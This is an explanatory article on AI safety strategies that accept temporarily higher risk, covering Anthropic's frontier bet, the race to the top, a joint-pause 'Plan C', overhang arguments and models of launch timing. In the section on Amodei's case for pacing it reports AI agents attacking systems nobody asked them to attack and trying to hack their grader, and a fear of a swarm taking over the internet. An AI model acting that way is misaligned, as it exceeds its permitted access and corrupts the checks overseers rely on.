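# Strategies for safer AI that pass through temporarily worse states

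## How a path to safety can lead through a worse state

Some plans for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe begin by making the situation more dangerous. Their defenders expect the added danger to be temporary and to lead to a safer position that they see no other way of reaching. For example, the leaders of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, think AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet they build it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes this as a "calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that place to others.

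Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges a drawback to the company's bet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company can do more to move its rivals towards better practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. By November 2026, when the essay appeared, he wanted developers to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he had also disclosed a training delay.

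Anthropic is a frontier company, meaning it develops the most capable AI models of its time. Much of the danger that worries its founders concerns alignment. Burden (2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. The worry grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

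### The valley between two peaks

The usual picture for a plan that passes through a worse state comes from evolutionary biology. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew something like a contour map. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) describes the ground as possible combinations of genes and the contour lines as marking fitness, roughly how well the carriers of a combination survive and reproduce. According to *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (2012), Wright thought the surface was very hilly, because genes that help in one combination are likely to harm in another.

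If fitness is pictured as height, natural selection moves a population up the nearest hill, because it works on whatever improvement is close at hand. The population then stays there, even if a much higher hill is next to it. The hilltop is a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse, although some large change would make them better. To walk to the higher hilltop, the population has to cross the valley between them and lose fitness on the way.

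Wright wanted to know how a species could "find its way from lower to higher peaks". Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) describe his answer in three phases in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*. It assumes a species that lives in many small local groups. First, because chance can outweigh selection in a small group, a group occasionally loses fitness and crosses a valley between peaks. Second, selection carries that group up the new peak. Third, the group sends out more migrants than its neighbours, and its gene combination spreads through the species.

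If one group of a species dies out in the valley, the rest are still on the old peak. The analogy fails for a civilisation, which has nobody left on the old peak to try again. *State space of x-risk trajectories* treats existential catastrophe and lasting safety as both absorbing states, which a civilisation never leaves once it enters them. A frontier company also can't enter the valley alone, so if Anthropic has misjudged its bet, the loss will fall on people who never heard of the bet.

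Biologists have also come to doubt that the descent is necessary as often as Wright believed. Coyne and colleagues accept that separate peaks exist and that populations can cross between them under some conditions. But they found little evidence that populations moving between peaks actually lose fitness for a while, and almost no observations that Wright's mechanism explains better than ordinary selection does. They also attacked the last phase. Barriers to the movement of genes often stop an adaptation that needed luck to arise from spreading beyond the group where it arose. (A company that finds a safer way to build AI has a similar problem with its competitors, who may not copy it.)

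Wright knew how much his drawing left out. He conservatively estimated that a true map of the gene combinations would need about 9,000 dimensions, and he drew two. Hills that look separate on a flat map may be connected by a ridge that runs in a direction the map omits. The same doubt applies to AI, so anyone who claims that safety lies across a valley needs some evidence that there is no ridge.

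Writers on AI have used the image of a valley before, though not always to describe a plan. The forum post *Valley of bad civilizational adequacy* describes one that a society might enter unintentionally, simply by governing itself better. Cheap energy, denser housing around San Francisco and easier immigration for skilled workers would all be good policy on ordinary grounds, but all of them could bring dangerous AI sooner, before the society was wise enough to handle it. The post considers several replies, including that the valley may not exist, since a society sensible enough to get growth right might well get AI right too.

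### Crossings, concessions and exits

A crossing is different because someone chooses it. The word covers deliberately entering a worse state in the expectation that it leads to a better one, where no direct route is available. A direct route would be a path to the safer state on which no step raises the danger. Whatever people make worse for the time being is the concession, and the plans under debate involve three kinds:

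- Capability gains: a developer builds stronger and more dangerous systems than it would otherwise want to exist.
- A compromised partnership: people who care about safety take money, custom or political backing from others whose aims conflict with it.
- Concentrated power: a few companies or governments hold control of AI that nobody would want them to keep.

One concession tends to lead to another. Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it funds research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. So a plan that starts with capability gains also needs customers and investors.

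The exit is the event or decision that ends the temporary worse state, such as a law, a treaty, a technical discovery, or a company's own decision to stop. Drift is a series of concessions that people describe as a crossing but that does not lead towards the promised better state. Drift and a real crossing can look the same from outside for years, because both consist of concessions and the people making them give the same reasons.

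Joe Carlsmith gives a deliberately simple way to measure "worse" in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. On a direct route, the developer widens the range through safety work before advancing the frontier. On a route that relies on capability gains, the developer first pushes the frontier towards or past the edge of the range, hoping that the stronger systems, or the influence that comes with having them, will then widen the range by more than the frontier advanced.

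Carlsmith also describes "waystations", which differ from valleys: they are intermediate goals that should make the rest of the path much easier once reached. One of his examples is a global pause on frontier development, which requires no new capability. Another is an AI system that can do alignment research, which requires someone to build a very capable system first. He points out that reaching either waystation doesn't settle what to do next.

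### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a society faces a 1% chance of catastrophe every year if it stays as it is. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Suppose it could instead accept a 4% annual risk for 5 years to reach a safer state, where the risk is 0.2% a year for the remaining 45. Its chance of survival would then be 0.96⁵ × 0.998⁴⁵, or 74.5%. These numbers are invented and support no conclusions about real AI, but they are useful for seeing how much the result depends on each assumption.

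| Path | Risk of catastrophe per year | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1% throughout | 60.5% |
| Cross in 5 years | 4% for 5 years, then 0.2% | 74.5% |
| Cross in 10 years | 4% for 10 years, then 0.2% | 61.4% |
| Cross in 11 years | 4% for 11 years, then 0.2% | 59.0% |
| Enter and never leave | 4% throughout | 13.0% |
| Direct route in 5 years | 1% for 5 years, then 0.2% | 86.9% |
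| Direct route in 20 years | 1% for 20 years, then 0.2% | 77.0% |

The five-year crossing eventually beats staying put by 14 percentage points. At the end of year 5, the society that crossed has an 81.5% chance of having survived, compared with 95.1% for the one that stayed, and it does not catch up until a little after year 24. Even with numbers that favour crossing, someone who cares mainly about the next two decades is better off staying put.

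Defenders and critics of crossings can agree on this multiplication but disagree about which numbers to use. They also disagree about whether a direct route exists, which matters a great deal. If the society can reach the same safer state without ever raising its risk above 1%, that route beats the five-year crossing even if it takes 24 years. Defenders of the crossing therefore have to show that the direct route is unavailable, that it would take more than a generation, or that nobody will in fact take it even though it is possible.

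The danger of staying put matters just as much. If it were 0.5% a year instead of 1%, staying would give 77.8% and the crossing would be the worse choice. The break-even point is just under 0.6%. This is why the word "regardless" matters in Anthropic's bet. If others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, the company can't keep the present low-risk by abstaining, and the comparison shifts in favour of the crossing. A critic who thinks that governments or rival companies could still hold back will estimate a lower annual risk from staying put.

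Whether the path is better than staying put also depends on how dangerous the worse state is and how long it lasts. If it lasts five years, the path is better as long as the risk stays below a threshold of just under 8% a year. At 4% a year, the path becomes worse than staying put if the worse state lasts longer than about 10 years. But a constant 4% is optimistic if the concession consists of capability gains, since recursive self-improvement could make each year more dangerous than the one before. If the risk starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point a year until the exit, the path is barely better than staying put when the worse state lasts six years, and worse when it lasts seven.

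All of these calculations assume that danger accumulates over time, so a shorter crossing is always safer, but some dangers don't work that way. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which deals with the release of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), uses a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. State risk comes from remaining in a situation and grows with every year spent there. Step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risk, comes from the move itself. A risk of 4% a year gives an 18.5% chance of catastrophe over five years. If that 18.5% came instead from a single act, such as switching on the first system of a new kind, hurrying towards the act would not reduce it, but preparing for longer might.

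That is close to the argument for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. On his view, some time in the valley is worthwhile. Whether a slow crossing is safer than a fast one depends on how much of the danger is state risk and how much is step risk. The invented example can't settle that question because it includes only state risk.

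The most demanding assumption is that the worse state ends. Suppose the society means to leave after five years but may fail, and that failure leaves it at 4% a year for the full 50 years. Its chance of survival is then only 13.0%. Write *p* for the probability that the exit happens on time. Crossing matches staying put when

74.5% × *p* + 13.0% × (1 − *p*) = 60.5%,

which gives a *p* of about 77%. A plan with three chances in four of ending on schedule is therefore worse than no plan, even though its intended outcome is 14 points better. And 77% is a lot to ask of a promise about the future behaviour of companies or governments, particularly if the crossing itself produces lock-in, a condition in which leaving has become impossible or prohibitively expensive.

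Real failures would often be less absolute. A society that leaves ten years late, in year 15, has a 50.5% chance over the whole period. It would have done better if it had never started, but it should still leave, even late.

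## Building frontier AI in order to slow it down later

In essays from September and November 2026, Amodei made the fullest public case for accepting capability gains. He starts from the premise of Anthropic's bet, that powerful AI is coming regardless. In his view, a company that refuses to build it either deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. He considers a halt to all AI development infeasible, and undesirable even if governments could arrange one, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

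Amodei next argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejects comparing it to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. People are less likely to lose control of a model if they train it carefully, can see clearly what is happening inside it, and are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. His argument needs this claim because if the technology itself fixed the risk, replacing a careless developer at the front with a careful one would not reduce it.

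*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes this as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But the argument is about much stronger systems, and success with today's systems is weak evidence that safeguards will work on those.

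Then comes influence: a leading company that behaves well pulls other companies' standards up. Amodei calls this the race to the top.

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal. He also thinks the need for extra time has become urgent, partly because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and partly because of an incident involving OpenAI (Anthropic's main rival) and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. He fears that within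 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Together, these steps give a company a reason to hurry early and slow down late. If it brings progress forward by a year while models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, safety research loses little. If it then uses its position to slow the field once models are worth studying, the gain could be much larger than the loss. This argument defends Anthropic's past work better than its future work, because by Amodei's own account the period when speeding up took little away from safety research is over. Speeding up the field in late 2026 uses up months that he considers valuable.

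The early months lost to this strategy may also have been more valuable than it assumes. When Anthropic published its views on safety in 2023, one forum commenter wanted the company to stop scaling and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models. Legislatures also benefit about as much from an extra year when models are weak as when they are strong.

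### The race to the top

Amodei describes several ways good practice can spread. Companies publish safety techniques that competitors can adopt. Responsible conduct attracts talented researchers, so other companies have to match it to hire them. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

His most concrete example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees that rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, because Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit, which gives candidates a motive to praise it. The evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the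 companies.

In an October reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply in full. Calvin had objected, among other things, to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better. In a November footnote, he said that the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully.

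The footnote matters because the concession is the extra capability, which is justified only if it brings extra influence. In the October reply, Amodei lists Anthropic's part in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, among the company's costly choices for safety. But a company in third place can also lobby for a law. To justify pushing ahead, he needs to show how much more a company achieves in first place than it would a few months behind, and nobody seems to have measured that.

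The downside is clearer, at least in kind. Amodei has acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz explains that this is hard to avoid because a company that races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on standards induces others to join both races. Rivals copy a leader's standards and its speed for the same reason, when they fear losing staff and customers to it, so anyone who expects a leader to raise standards a lot across the field should also expect it to speed the field up a lot.

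Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there and resigned in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers strong models to distil, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs.

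A 2023 comment supports the middle part of this history. Its writer had recently heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, but not at the actual front, so that its research stayed relevant. The research argument, which was prominent at the time, was that some safety problems may appear only in models close to human ability and that some safety techniques need large models to work. It justifies being close behind the leader but gives no reason to overtake, whereas the argument from influence does give one. By 2025 a critic's forum post, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, described the strategy as staying on the frontier to have "a seat at the table".

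### Burning a lead

A company could also get as far ahead as possible, then stop and use its lead to work on safety until rivals catch up. People call this burning a lead. It requires a gap between the leader and its rivals, whereas the race to the top can work among evenly matched companies. Amodei distinguishes the two, saying that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

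The blogger Scott Alexander defends burning a lead as a fallback. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, published in October, sorts plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a position he opposes.) Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and he prefers it. Plan C is for a world where nobody achieves such a pause and the race goes on. It would work like this:

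1. Companies that take alignment seriously build up as long a joint lead as they can over the fastest company that doesn't.
2. When their models are on the brink of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, they agree to pause together.
3. They put their effort into alignment for as long as the joint lead lasts.
4. Just before the fastest outsider catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

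A joint pause can last much longer than a pause by one company. Suppose company A reaches the brink two weeks before company B, and company C, which won't pause, is ten weeks behind B. A can pause for two weeks before B catches up, or for 12 weeks if B pauses too.

Alexander wants the companies to stop at the last moment because alignment research should go best with the most advanced models. To do that, they must know where the brink is and how soon the outsider will arrive, and nobody can observe either directly. If they stop too early, they use up their lead on less informative models, and if they stop too late, they have already built the AI they feared. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He was criticizing Amodei's proposal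 to slow down, but the comparison fits Plan C even better, since under Plan C the driver tries to stop as close to the edge as possible.

Companies may also be bad at this kind of decision. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) discusses a different proposal, in which companies promise to pause if others do. He points out that such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors will do, which companies tend not to do. A plan that depends on guessing a rival's arrival date has the same weakness.

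In the last step, the outsider's progress sets the deadline, and the alignment work may not be finished by then. If it isn't, the companies must release a system they don't trust or let a careless competitor go first. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but says it is hard to think of a better one if a global pause doesn't come in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with much of the post but accepts its central point that a global pause is the best option and probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes come from carrying out Plan C well.

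Other critics object to who gets to use the plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In his view, both amount to arguing that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He applies Alexander's own earlier test of whether a tactic works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, and finds that racing works equally well for both. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Ben Pace (2026) imagines drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens who arm themselves to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest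 them too.

In an answer that Pace quotes, Alexander says he would much rather have a pause that includes everyone or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one, and Zarkesh gives a reason to take that risk seriously. Much of Anthropic's justification for pushing ahead is that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the more charitably it views OpenAI, the harder its own acceleration becomes to defend. Plan C depends on Anthropic distrusting its closest rival for years and then, within weeks, relying on that rival's word.

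### What a month of lead must be worth

Another invented example shows what defenders of joining the frontier have to believe. Suppose that Anthropic's presence there means that somebody reaches the brink 12 months sooner than anyone otherwise would, and that Anthropic then has a three-month lead. Safety research loses 12 ordinary months and gains three months with the most advanced models. If one month of lead is worth *v* ordinary months, joining the frontier pays only when

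3 × *v* > 12,

so each month of lead has to be worth more than four ordinary ones. In general, *v* has to exceed the acceleration divided by the lead.

| Danger comes sooner by | 1-month lead | 2-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 months | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

This way of counting slightly favors joining. If the 12 months measure how much sooner the *rivals* arrive, the lead is subtracted from ordinary research time, and the threshold in the main example rises from four to five.

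A value above four isn't absurd. If a company normally puts a fifth of its researchers on safety and moves the rest over during the pause, it has five times as many people on the problem, although many of them will be new to it. The models would be better subjects for study, for the reason Amodei gives. They could also do much of the research themselves, and thousands of copies working continuously might get through a year of experiments in a few weeks.

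But there are several reasons to doubt it:

- Everyone loses the ordinary months, including universities, government institutes and the safety teams of other companies. Only the people who have access to the paused models gain the lead months.
- If current models already teach researchers a great deal, the months that Anthropic gives up are valuable too, and the ratio falls.
- The assistants in the pause would be the very systems whose alignment is in doubt, so people would have to check their work, and checking takes time.
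- Some tasks need calendar time whatever the size of the workforce. Governments have to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and researchers may have to watch a system for months to see how it behaves.

Lifland (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He says the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with help from AI. If five more years of ordinary research were necessary, a three-month lead could replace them only if each month produced as much as 20 months of ordinary research. If that much research is needed, making the lead slightly longer or shorter would hardly matter.

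The acceleration is as uncertain as the value of the lead. One commenter on Anthropic's 2023 statement guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another replied that Anthropic had at least held Claude back, and that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT set off the wave of excitement. If the field would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic, the acceleration might be three months or less, and a three-month lead would need no special value to make up for it. Defenders of the bet have good reason to argue this, since it follows from the claim that others will build AI anyway, but it fits less well with the claim that Anthropic strongly influences its rivals.

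The calculation so far leaves out the race to the top, which would improve the ordinary months. Suppose the brink is 60 months away if Anthropic abstains and 48 if it joins. If its example makes everyone's safety work 25% more productive over those 48 months, the field gets the equivalent of 60 and loses nothing, even if Anthropic has no lead to use for slowing down. With a 10% improvement, each month of a three-month lead must be worth 2.4 ordinary months. If competition instead makes safety work 10% less productive, each must be worth 5.6. A modest effect that lasts for years can matter more than anything a company does in its last three months, so a defender of Anthropic is probably better off arguing about standards than about leads.

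### How long the lead would be

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, who writes on the forum LessWrong, addresses the weakest number in Plan C. The post describes the plan that Anthropic's behaviour suggests rather than its stated one. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause to use up its lead on alignment research, finish the AI's rapid self-improvement, and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive action that would remove the danger from other developers.

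Amodei's description of the race to the top contradicts this reading. Inferring a plan from behaviour is always somewhat speculative, because a company that wanted only influence might build much the same models.

CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed. Its first objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than one month to use for slowing down. If the strategy accelerated AI by 12 months, each month of such a lead would have to be worth more than 12 ordinary months to make up for it. Scores from November 2026 are consistent with a short lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another. This is only a rough check, because index scores don't convert neatly into months and companies may have stronger models in house.

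The stopping point is also a problem. A company that pauses at the most capable AI it thinks it can control is relying on its own judgement about control, which is the main worry. Too much caution would lose it some useful research, but if it is overconfident, it may lose control of the AI before it pauses.

Defenders have several replies. The simplest is that CA23's estimate concerns Anthropic alone. If OpenAI is the company close behind and joins the pause, the relevant lead is the one the two companies have over everyone else. This is the best reply in theory, but it depends on the trust that Zarkesh found lacking.

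A defender could also say that a lead of weeks might grow if Anthropic's models speed up its research before its rivals have models as good. But the rivals will soon have similar help, and then they will catch up faster. A rival that needs three months to catch up at today's speed would need only about three weeks if its research went four times as fast.

Developers might not need a lead in order to slow down if governments held them all to the same pace. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on alignment while preserving their commercial position and the United States' advantage. Under such rules, the capability gains from building frontier AI would be useful only if they had helped bring the rules about. Lifland doubts that domestic rules would be enough, because he thinks many years are needed and the American lead over China is far shorter.

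CA23 also makes some points in the strategy's defence. It grants that lasting safety is very hard to achieve, that few other plans describe the whole route to it, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The last two points support the race to the top much more than they support burning a lead.

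CA23 also concedes that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but in that case the pause would achieve almost nothing. A lead of a few weeks helps only in the narrow range of cases where alignment is hard enough to remain unsolved at the brink but easy enough to finish in those weeks. In 2023 an Anthropic employee wrote that opinion inside the company averaged out to a nearly even spread across optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. The employee explained that in the most pessimistic scenarios, the first goal is to recognise the situation and find evidence that could persuade the world. A month at the brink might be enough for that, but only if the company then publishes the evidence and holds the system back, which is the opposite of Plan C's final step.

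## Advancing sooner to avoid a larger danger later

Anthropic's bet depends on who reaches the frontier. Other arguments for faster progress apply whoever makes it, because a danger may be easier to survive if it comes early or passes quickly. The temporary drawback is again more capable AI, but nobody has to keep a promise to slow down later, because the progress itself would carry society past the dangerous stage.

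### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential, such as computing power or known methods, that could produce a sudden jump in capability. Suppose governments stop companies from training stronger models for five years. Chip makers keep building faster chips, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. When the ban ends, developers can use all these improvements at once. They skip the systems that would have appeared in those five years, so nobody has had the chance to study, regulate or get used to them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In his more extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

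In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued that the safest combination was artificial general intelligence (AGI) that came soon and then improved slowly, partly because an early start would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump in capability. It also wanted to release gradually stronger systems so that people and institutions could adapt. That July, Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, made the narrower case that researchers should share information about what language models could and couldn't do, even if it attracted investment. He thought that agents that write out their reasoning in words were relatively easy to oversee, and that if developers neglected them, someone could later exploit the same idea with stronger models.

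Both arguments date from a time when developers had a lot of room to scale up. In the spring of 2023, the final training run of a leading model cost perhaps $40 million, a tiny sum for technology companies worth around a trillion dollars. In 2025 the five largest American technology firms made capital investments of $380 billion, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Much of the new hardware exists because of AI, so faster progress now leads factories to make more chips, in addition to using up those they would have made anyway. And if AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, as Amodei believes, an early gain in capability makes the next one come sooner, so progress becomes less smooth. The public has also had about four years of experience with chatbots, so a further early warning is less useful than it was in 2023.

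The argument still counts against a badly designed pause, and the model in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, can be used to estimate how much. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer's progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, half of it goes to capability research, and quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research.

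Suppose this developer stops capability research for a year and then resumes it as before. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it starts at twice the speed, and progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 11. The 12-month pause delays the end point by only about five months, and people have seven fewer months to deal with whatever happens along the way.

But Gan uses the same growth in computing power to argue for waiting. After a year's delay, the developer could follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of a half, and put the rest into safety research. In Gan's scenario, which takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 8% if the developer first does only safety research for a while, then follows the original schedule with all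 its spare computing power on safety. This result is based on safety research being much less productive than in the scenario's central estimate. Customers lose a lot under this plan, getting nothing for the first two years and missing out on 13% of the value of AI services over five.

Gan's numbers are not measurements, and the model represents competition only as a fixed deadline for each milestone. But the two cases differ only in what the developer does after the pause. An overhang is a reason to limit the speed of development when a pause ends, and it counts against pausing only if nobody can impose that limit.

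Methods are harder to limit than chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader paused and methods kept improving at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. He guesses that an international pause could hold for a few years but probably not for decades.

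### Growth that raises yearly risk and lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general case for speed, about technology as a whole. They start from the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and assume that it depends on how advanced technology is. On a graph of the hazard rate over time, the area under the curve is the total risk. If δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, then

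total risk = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

A society that moves through a range of technology twice as fast spends half as long at each level and so runs half the risk there, even if each new level is more dangerous than the last. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, risk accumulates without limit, and catastrophe is certain whether society keeps to today's speed or speeds up temporarily. Standing still doesn't help either, since any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to certainty.

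The hazard rate falls in their fuller model because people get richer. A planner can give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, α measures how much technology raises the danger, and β measures how much giving up consumption lowers it. A poor society keeps everything, so its yearly risk rises as technology advances. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and its future is worth more, and at some point it starts paying for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the way pollution can rise and then fall as a country develops.

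In one paper's worked example, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rate peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology leaped ten years ahead, the hazard rate would rise at once to 0.12% a year, but the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points because the world would have skipped ten risky years. This gain is small enough that a one-off risk of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel it.

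The result also needs several assumptions:

- β has to be larger than α. A society can then lower its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all its gains on safety. Otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing.
- Extra consumption has to lose its value quickly. Economists measure this with a number usually written γ, and the chance of long-term survival is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. The worked example uses 1.5.
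- The danger has to be state risk, which comes from having a technology. If each invention carries a fixed step risk instead, hurrying leaves the total unchanged.
- Everything that affects safety has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology but safeguards improve only with the calendar. There, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero.
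- Somebody has to choose safety on society's behalf once it is worth the price.

Frontier companies are speeding up AI capabilities while courts and legislatures work at much the same pace as before, so the counterexample may describe AI better than the main model does. The assumption of a sensible planner is also doubtful. One objection, raised in a forum discussion of an early version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was that countries, however rich, spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attaches a similar condition to the curve, which comes down unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it.

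Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself is dangerous. A race to automate AI research could well involve both. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against the view that stagnation is safe, but it doesn't settle whether AI is now moving too fast or too slowly.

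### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom considers only superintelligence, and only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now living will otherwise die of something.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when

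(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. But this only compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous, they have to weigh the improvement against the deaths that happen in the meantime. Bostrom derives the best waiting time:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. The formula gives these results:

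| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short when safety research is very productive, because the necessary work is soon done. They can also be short when it is very unproductive, because people would die during a longer wait while safety barely improved. When productivity is between these extremes, a high starting risk can justify waiting a decade or more.

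Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists and a burst of progress just after, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. The burst might last a year or so before the easier problems run out. He sums up his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists, and in some, speeding up beforehand is also worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner.

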